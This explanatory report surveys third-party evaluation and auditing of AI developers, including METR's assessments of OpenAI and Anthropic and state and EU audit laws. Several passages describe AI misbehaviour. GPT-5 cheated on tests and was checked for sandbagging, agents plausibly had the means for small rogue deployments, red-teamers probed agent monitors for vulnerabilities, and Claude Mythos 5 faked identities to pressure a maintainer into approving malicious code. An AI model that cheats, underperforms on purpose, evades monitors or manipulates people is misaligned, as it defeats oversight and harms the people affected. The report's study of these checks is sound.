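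A developer can give assessors more than access to the model. When METR tested GPT-5 in August 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review helped it conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming strategically, and caught many cases of the model cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. The checklist is useful only if OpenAI's answers are accurate, but a company that answers falsely takes a risk it would not take if nobody had asked. METR expected to need considerable further work to extend the approach to more capable models.

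METR also reviewed the methods of OpenAI's own experiments on gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI published. In October 2025, METR summarised its recommendations and what OpenAI had done about them. A developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, so an outsider's advice on these experiments is useful even if it doesn't lead to a verdict.

None of this covers models that a company uses internally and may never release. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release was not an adequate framework for managing AI risk, and in early 2026 it tried a different kind of assessment with four companies.

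### Four companies at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examines whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR assessed the companies as they were between 16 February and 16 March, regardless of what they were releasing at the time.

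Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited written reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its AI was improving. METR combined this with its own tests, published research and the results of an exercise in which one of its researchers attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems. It then wrote a private report for each company. METR also wrote the public report, and the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose. No established template existed for this process, and a law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), helped METR structure and negotiate the agreements.

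METR organised its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions an agent could take, motive is whether it might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against the company's efforts to deal with it. It expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

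"Plausibly" is vague, and the finding does not mean that any company had a rogue deployment. It also applies to the industry rather than a particular firm. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report would be little help to a customer choosing between the four.

The agreements gave the companies no right to approve the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But each company could redact or anonymise its own non-public information. METR noted such changes only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

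A company could also leave silently at any point before approving the use of its non-public information. If a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and left, readers could not tell. The option may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part in something so new, but it means the report covers only companies that were willing to stay.

METR is candid about how much it depended on the companies' goodwill. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary caution, but the high bar for contesting redactions is harder to defend, because it preserved METR's good relations with the companies by leaving readers without the redacted evidence. METR stands by its conclusions but says it did not design the pilot to provide robust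 accountability.

### How fast AI is speeding up research at Anthropic

METR's next large assessment examined one company, Anthropic, in much more depth. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and conducted about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This is roughly half a year of one person's work. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before, and how much of the change was due to AI doing part of the research.

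*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared with it, including data on the main stages of training, the computing power spent on each, test scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, though the company was free to refuse any particular request. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not provide them, so the team relied on internal data and conversations with staff.

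The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent rate as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses | From 1.1 to 2.9 |
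| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of its former progress in one year, though it would hardly have sped up if the true figure were 1.1. The confidence interval in the main analysis understates the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and from METR's assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. Brinsa reports that changing this assumption produces the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

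METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 is lower either because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The overall judgement of about 2 also draws on evidence other than benchmarks, and not everyone on the team agreed with it.

Access to internal records made a clear difference to one part of the analysis. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make it much harder to believe that progress jumped once, with the company's Mythos model, and then continued at the old pace. As Mowshowitz explains, someone who looked only at released models could argue that it did. METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, so it could place the unreleased models on the same timeline as the others.

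The cause of the acceleration is less certain. Bot Mutiny reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

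METR heard possible explanations in the interviews but could not settle the matter from them. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. They could feel that much faster while the company's models improved only about twice as fast as before, because a researcher who writes code in minutes still has to wait for the training run, and many experiments lead nowhere.

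### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as it was entitled to do. METR listed the kinds of material it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

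McCandlish's point is reasonable, because Anthropic's chief executive has called for the industry to slow down, and a public explanation of how to speed up would work against that. But withholding the explanation is a serious loss to readers. Cotra, who works at METR, had argued in September that outside scientists should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should be able to read the evidence and form their own views on hard scientific questions instead of trusting the evaluators' judgement. The assessment falls well short of that standard, because a reader who has only the benchmark analysis, with alternatives running from 1.1 to 2.9, cannot work out independently why METR settled on about 2.

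Showing the evidence to someone who does not compete with Anthropic would help. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and supports a proposal to subpoena the company for it. Lawmakers could hire other experts to check METR's reasoning, though they would not necessarily interpret the evidence better than METR did.

Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped part of the assessment midway. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but had not reached any conclusion when Anthropic cancelled the check. This is more troubling than the redactions, because METR could still use the redacted evidence in reaching its conclusions.

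The job-offer problem that Bak-Coleman had illustrated with a hypothetical example also arose in this assessment. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down the company's offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work, which seems reasonable for a small team.

### Checking "not yet by a factor of 2"

On the same day, METR published its review of what Anthropic had told the public about the same subject in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's position at the time was that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into its products, and that AI was making research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2".

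An outsider with only the public report could ask whether this was plausible but could not check it. METR had the private version and could compare the two. Brinsa describes what it found:

- The company's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low.
- The private version also contained the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".
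- From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

The public statement was therefore not false, since 1.97 and the company's own central estimate were both below 2. But a reader would probably have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean that the company was some way below 2, or at least sure that it was below. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Testing a model could not have revealed this problem, because it was in how the company described its own estimate.

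The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for it. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches the threshold for dramatic acceleration if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks it already has, though she did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

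The claim is hard to assess partly because "a factor of 2" can mean two things. The public statement, as Benzinga summarises it, compared the pace of research with what it would have been without AI, while the policy compares it with the pace in an earlier period. Suppose progress has doubled since that period and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, which is METR's rough guess for October. Without AI, progress would still be 1.2 times the old rate, so AI makes the company about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2). Anthropic could then cross its threshold and still say truthfully that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. An auditor would need to establish which comparison the company meant before judging the claim.

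Anthropic made its statement in August, but readers did not learn until November how close the private estimate was to 2. By then METR's description of the company was three months out of date, and Anthropic had been moving at about double its former speed in the meantime.

### Earlier reviews of Anthropic's claims

METR had been doing this kind of checking for a year. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts with METR, which agreed with the company's assessment. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and the 3 March revision of the corresponding report for Claude Opus 4.6.

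The May 2026 review, the first to cover automated research, is the most critical. Anthropic had partly relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. METR spent eleven weeks on that question later in the year.

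METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. After Anthropic released the model, METR's own evaluations suggested that it could not automate research in key fields, and nobody publicly reported that it had. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the company's report. The report's poor argument matters more than its correct conclusion to anyone deciding whether to trust the company's future reports.

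Anthropic was already revising its report when METR published its first review, and METR wrote a second review to cover the changes. An outside check can therefore improve a company's published reasoning as well as assess it. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

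### Working inside the companies

Outsiders had worked inside frontier developers before anyone promised embedded evaluators. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The researcher, acting in place of an AI model, found several new vulnerabilities. METR (2026) concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because monitors able to read the researcher's planning would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

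One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, later did a similar exercise at OpenAI. They also found vulnerabilities, in a monitoring system as it existed up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified this. These exercises gave both companies specific problems to fix, which a general judgement about risk seldom does. A follow-up visit to OpenAI to check the patches would be a small, well-defined audit.

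In September 2026, Amodei proposed a more lasting arrangement. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic said the aim was for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

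The headline of Abdullahi (2026), *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, goes slightly further than Anthropic's own phrase, "employee-like". That phrase does not specify which kind of employee, and a new engineer and a senior risk assessor see very different things. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks for a senior risk assessor's access. Anthropic also said that evaluators would share evidence as well as conclusions, but three weeks later METR published an assessment without most of its best evidence.

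In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI promised access to checkpoints, which METR did not use at Anthropic. Checkpoints let an assessor test a model's behaviour directly instead of relying on the company's scores.

The table compares four arrangements, from the least access to the most.

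| Arrangement | Access | Scope | Duration | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on DeepSeek and Qwen | The models, as available to anyone | The models' abilities | Up to METR | No say for the developers |
| METR's four-company pilot | Internal models with their written reasoning, and non-public information | Whether internal agents could start a rogue deployment | One month | METR controls the report; each company can redact its own information or leave silently |
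| METR's acceleration assessment at Anthropic | Internal records and about 15 interviews, but no use of unreleased models | The pace of AI progress and its causes | Eleven weeks | METR controls its conclusions; Anthropic can redact non-public information, and METR can disclose that it has |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | Checkpoints, code, training data and researchers, as needed | Varies by assessment | Four months planned | Apollo can use what staff say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |

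The order of the middle two rows is debatable. METR could question the models directly in the four-company pilot but not at Anthropic, where it learned far more about how the company develops its models. The access in the pilot might be more useful for judging what a model would do if nobody were watching, while the records and interviews would be more useful for checking whether a company's account of its research is accurate.

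Publication terms do not get steadily worse as access increases, but the only assessments in which the developer has no say over publication are those it did not help with. METR's right to disclose Anthropic's redactions improves on the pilot, in which some details were removed without a note. Apollo's restriction is narrower than a general right to redact, but it could affect information that exists only in people's heads.

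Outside tests can also cause harm. Bot Mutiny reports that in a test by the UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer on the code-sharing site GitHub into approving malicious code. Anthropic disclosed the incident, and the institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. Agreements with evaluators should therefore state who is responsible for containing a model during a test, as well as who may publish the results.

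### Which of these were audits

An audit needs stated criteria or claims to judge against, and most of this work had none. The tests by the two government institutes, and METR's tests of DeepSeek and Qwen, were evaluations of what models could do. An auditor could use any of the results as evidence, for example by comparing a model's score with a limit its developer had promised to stay below. The attacks on monitoring systems were also evaluations, because the testers looked for weaknesses without a standard for how many would be acceptable.

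METR's test of GPT-5 is closer to an audit, since METR used the checklist to question OpenAI about the conditions behind the results. But METR used the answers to interpret its own measurements, not to judge OpenAI's claims.

The Frontier Risk Report is the hardest to classify. It was a fairly thorough risk assessment for its length, but probably not an audit. METR defined a rogue deployment, gathered evidence under fixed headings and reported a conclusion about four organisations. Those headings could reasonably be called criteria, but they included no threshold for how much evidence of motive or opportunity would be enough, so another team could have used them and reached a different answer. The companies had also made no common claim for METR to test.

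In the acceleration assessment, METR tried to find a number that Anthropic's own researchers could not agree on. This was not an audit, although METR had more internal data than most AI auditors could hope for. It resembled the kind of investigation Cotra favours, in which outsiders form hypotheses and look for evidence as scientists do. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident was similar, except that it tried to explain a particular event.

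METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports meet the working definition. In each case Anthropic made a claim, and METR compared it with evidence that included non-public material and published its findings. The review of the August claims is the clearest example because METR could check a specific public sentence against the private text behind it. The reviews would not satisfy stricter definitions that require accredited auditors or an examination of the whole company. The reviews were also not equally independent, since Anthropic could have vetoed the October one.

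METR lists five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. Anthropic wrote the claims reviewed in all five, and the list contains no comparable review of a risk report from Google, Meta or OpenAI.

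## Audits that laws, agreements and customers require

METR could review Anthropic's claims only because Anthropic let it. Companies that use or sell ordinary AI products often have less choice, because a law or a customer requires outside checks. These checks are already routine in some markets, though most are much narrower than METR's reviews.

### New York City's hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or screens candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

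Almost anyone can be the auditor, because the city requires no licence or training. It rules out people who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, who work for the employer or the supplier, or who have a financial interest in either. The employer or the supplier chooses and pays the auditor.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that accepts or rejects candidates, the formula is:

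impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for a job, and the tool passes 240 men and 120 women to the next round. The selection rate is 40% for men and 30% for women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. US federal guidance has long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish the 0.75 and keep using the tool, although a rejected candidate might use the figure in a lawsuit under other laws.

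If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. This can miss a disparity among the highest scorers. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1, even if the employer interviews only the top 5% and nearly all of them are men.

A tool that chose candidates at random would also have impact ratios close to 1. Age and disability are outside the calculation altogether.

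Few employers have published audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does that. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website therefore can't tell whether the company ignored the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool doesn't count.

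The city has done little to detect non-compliance. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, which is a poor way to enforce this law because candidates who never received a notice are unlikely to know that software rejected them.

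The part of the law that requires an auditor works reasonably well, since anyone with the data can calculate the ratios. The difficulty is getting employers to admit they need an audit.

### Conformity assessment in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk AI system must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. Most suppliers can carry out this process, called a conformity assessment, themselves. The requirements include risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

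| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and most other uses that the Act lists as high-risk | The supplier |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The supplier, if it fully applies the EU's official standards; otherwise usually an outside body |
| AI that serves as a safety component in a product with its own safety law, such as a lift or a medical device | Whoever the product's own law requires, often an outside body |

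The outside assessor is a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has approved for the work. It examines the supplier's quality management and technical documentation, and can see the training and test data. If the supplier's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must run its own. It can also get access to the trained model if it has tried every other reasonable way to check the system. That is a stronger right than any evaluator of a frontier developer has today, because a supplier that refuses access can't get its certificate.

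A supplier that assesses itself goes through the same requirements, but no one checks its answers first. Regulators can ask for the paperwork later. The Act's preamble says the EU should limit outside assessment "at least initially", partly because professional certifiers have little experience with risks of this kind. This is a sensible reason to start slowly, though certifiers won't get much experience if few suppliers need them.

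In New York, an outside auditor therefore answers one narrow question about a hiring tool, while in the EU the supplier answers a long list of questions about its own product. An employer would learn more from a good EU self-assessment than from a New York audit, but would have to trust the supplier.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, largely because the standards were late. On that timetable, suppliers don't yet have to complete the assessments, and there is no record of how well the assessments work. Conformity assessment doesn't apply to general-purpose models themselves, which have separate rules under the Act. The Commission's AI Office supervises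 their developers directly.

### What business customers ask for

Companies that buy AI software often ask the supplier for a certificate or an accountant's report, whether or not a law requires one. The most common AI-specific request is probably for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems.

To get the certificate, a company has to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, and correct the problems it finds. The certifier usually reads the company's documents first, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company does what the documents describe. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

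The standard sets no minimum accuracy for a model and no limit on how often the model may make harmful mistakes. If a company's policy is to investigate every complaint about its medical chatbot, the certifier can check whether somebody investigated a sample of 20 complaints. The certifier would not normally ask the chatbot any medical questions. The company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a buyer needs to check that it covers the product on offer.

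American software buyers more often ask for a SOC 2 report, for which an accountant examines a service company's controls over security and, if the company wishes, over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A "Type 1" report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a "Type 2" report also covers whether they worked over several months. For a Type 2 report, the accountant might check how quickly a sample of 25 employees who left during the period lost access to customer data. This is a proper assurance engagement that ends with an opinion, but the criteria predate AI agents, and an agent running on a secure server could still promise customers refunds they aren't due.

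AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the start-up AIUC, is an attempt to fill that gap. Certification involves technical tests of the agent. For example, a tester might try to trick a customer-service agent into revealing another customer's address. Desai reports that the American accountants' institute (AICPA) and AIUC recently announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and includes new tests every quarter.

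The pairing makes sense because each half covers something the other misses, and quarterly tests leave less time for results to become outdated. But the tests cover only the agent a customer buys, so they reveal little about how the developer of the underlying model trained it or what that developer runs internally.

### A prototype that covers process and outcomes

None of these checks covers both how an organisation built an AI system and how well the system turned out. Kim and colleagues designed a prototype that is meant to do both. The assessor works through four steps:

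1. Identify the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of the communities the system affects.
2. Interview them about every stage of the system's life, from the original reason for building it to monitoring after launch, and collect the data, code, models and documents.
3. Grade each aspect of the system twice, once for process and once for outcome, on a four-point scale from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading".
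4. Combine the results into one grade for the whole system and write a report with recommendations.

The assessor gives one of four final grades: inadequate access, below baseline expectations, meets the baseline but not best practice, or meets best practice. The grade for inadequate access is a good idea because it makes plain in the report that a company withheld its records. Without that grade, an assessor might give a favourable opinion based only on the records the company provided.

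The list includes whether the system suits the way the organisation works. The process is "Lagging" if the team never considered how people do the task today, and the outcome is "Lagging" if the old way is better than the AI system on every relevant point. A bias auditor or a SOC 2 accountant would have no reason to ask these questions, though they are useful.

The researchers tried the prototype on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, which had already shut it down. They interviewed four employees there. The other was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. It was still in testing, and they interviewed seven people there.

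The interviews turned up problems. A leader at the private firm said the tagging tool came from the business's "aggressiveness" to show it was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the project was feasible. A designer described "building something that no one was asking for". At the public agency, an end-user wanted to know what effect the housing tool would have in practice but had no way to find out. Staff turnover had also left gaps in what anyone could remember, and the housing tool was on its third team of developers.

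Six experts in assurance, auditing or governance then heard a ten-minute presentation of the prototype and gave their opinions. Most thought it was sound and easy enough to learn. Three warned that assessors might make errors, for example because their skills or judgements differed. One found it too general, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. A lawyer at a car manufacturer could not "fathom any organization" they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

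This evidence is encouraging but thin. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documents, so they tested the interviews much more thoroughly than the assessment of outcomes. They interviewed nobody from the affected communities, and they ran the pilots themselves. No second team graded the same systems for comparison. Kim and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory, and say that a real test would follow systems over several years to see whether they improved. PwC, an accounting firm with a commercial interest in assurance, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the work.

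### State laws for frontier developers

Until 2026 no American state required an outside audit of a frontier developer. Illinois now does, and California and Virginia have passed laws that might lead to more audits without requiring any.

**Illinois.** Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's AI safety law on 6 July 2026. The law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the yearly audit as a significant step beyond the laws in California and New York. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), but the audit duty starts a year later.

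The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they have complied with the Act's main safety section. The requirement covers developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

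The auditor must have experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

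The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also list the auditors, their conflicts of interest and their methods, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must generally describe each redaction and the reason for it.

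The Act settles much of what METR has had to negotiate with each company. A developer can't cancel the audit halfway and go without one for the year, as Anthropic could when it dropped part of METR's assessment. But the developer still chooses the auditor and decides what to redact from the report. The attorney general can request the report only with the same redactions, so the auditor may be the only outsider sure to see the full evidence.

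The Act is weakest on criteria. A developer must publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects, such as how it sets danger thresholds and protects unreleased models. The Act doesn't specify where the thresholds should be, so a developer that sets a very high threshold and sticks to it could get a clean report. The Act also requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which exist for company accounts but not yet for frontier AI.

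However, the same section of the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. An auditor who checks compliance with the whole section would therefore have to consider what the developer has told the public. If Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" counted as a statement about catastrophic risk, an Illinois auditor might compare it with the company's private estimates. Checking public statements in this way could be the most valuable part of the audit.

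**California.** Governor Gavin Newsom approved two laws on 9 September 2026. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for "independent verification organisations", which are auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. The law explicitly doesn't require any company to hire one, and the office of its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls it a voluntary framework. Companies have a reason to take part, because a court hearing a claim for harm can take an audit into account, although the audit doesn't decide the case.

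The second law regulates auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit from 1 January 2029 without joining a state register. A covered audit examines controls that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor can't assess its own earlier work, assign someone who held a relevant job at the company in the past 12 months, or let its staff seek a job there during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit, but the final law leaves this out, so they can seek one as soon as the audit ends.

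Auditors register by supplying their own description of their services and methods, without a test of skill, and the state must publish a warning that it doesn't endorse them. Licensed accountants can meet most of the requirements by following their profession's existing rules. The best provision may be the requirement that each report describe gaps in the auditor's evidence and access, which would make it harder to pass off a narrow audit as a broad one. But the report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require the company to publish it.

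**Virginia.** Virginia has so far required only a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) direct a legislative commission to study whether a framework for independent verification organisations is feasible. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 July 2026. A companion act, *Chapter 426*, set a deadline of 1 November for the commission's report and asked the commission to consider licences for auditors only if it recommended a framework. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, describes the commission's task as recommending a licensing law, which goes further than the acts do.

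### Proposals in Congress

No federal law requires an audit of a frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, expressed support for this requirement in September 2026. It was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment, though it endorsed only parts of the bill. Its support is significant, but a company loses less by accepting a rule that also binds its competitors than by volunteering alone.

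The sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, has since revised it. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the new version would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but it has no binding federal safety standards. Auditors working under it would still need criteria from elsewhere, most likely state law or the audited company's own policies.

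Two other proposals had appeared by 4 December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Companies have made similar arrangements with METR and Apollo, but the government evaluators would not need a company's permission to stay. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft from June, has a section on audits by independent verification organisations. All of these remain proposals, and none of the three bills that Transformer describes would override stronger state laws. If one of them passed, a developer might still need its Illinois audit, although Illinois accepts compliance with a federal law that it has recognised as having equivalent audit requirements.

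### The White House accord

The agreement that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 will probably produce audits sooner than any of these laws. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes four layers: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Desai explains that each company sets up controls and monitors its own risks. Outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work, internal teams deal with the problems, and an independent board committee oversees the findings and the company's response.

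An evaluator who only measured a model and reported the score would not satisfy this description, because a score doesn't show whether a company's controls work. The accord therefore describes something closer to an audit than the phrase "auditors or evaluators" suggests. The board committee's role is also sensible, because it gives the auditor somebody to tell if managers ignore a finding. A listed company has a similar committee of independent directors that deals with its financial auditor.

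But the accord has no rules on conflicts of interest and, as Desai complained, doesn't define who counts as a qualified or independent auditor. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." "Police yourselves" is a little unfair, because the agreement does call for outsiders, but it accurately describes who can enforce the terms.

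The president also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Such a board could write the missing definitions, but it would need to do so quickly to affect the first audits, since the companies have agreed to hire their auditors by the end of December.

### What each rule settles

The table compares the rules and standards on four points that matter to anyone who relies on an audit. It omits the bills in Congress because they could still change, and Virginia's study because it settles none of these points.

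| Rule or standard | Criteria | Auditor's qualifications | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's bias audit | A formula, with no pass mark | Independence only | No general right to examine the tool | Summary of results |
| EU assessment by an outside body | The Act's requirements, with standards to add detail | Approval by a national authority | Documents and data; the model as a last resort | Declaration and certificate, but no full report |
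| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Detailed, for management only | A companion standard for certifiers | Records and staff within the chosen scope | Usually the certificate alone |
| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | Published criteria for controls and agents | Licensed accountants for SOC 2 | Evidence about the controls; tests of the agent | SOC 2 report usually for customers only |
| Kim and colleagues' prototype | Graded descriptions of good practice | Expertise expected, but no formal test yet | A separate grade if access is inadequate | Undecided |
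| Illinois | The Act's duties and the developer's own framework | Competence in general terms; no financial interest | All materials reasonably necessary | Redacted report within 30 days |
| California's two laws | Existing standards where available; more work due by 2028 | Registration and independence rules from 2029 | No right of access; the report must describe gaps | No duty to publish the report |
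| White House accord | Whether the company's controls work | Undefined | No enforceable right | No enforceable duty |

Audit criteria are most precise when the question is narrow. New York can give its auditors a formula because it asks only about selection rates. Audits of frontier developers raise much broader questions. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that there is little agreement about the key risks, and that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to. Lawmakers have responded by asking developers to write their own frameworks and auditors to check them.

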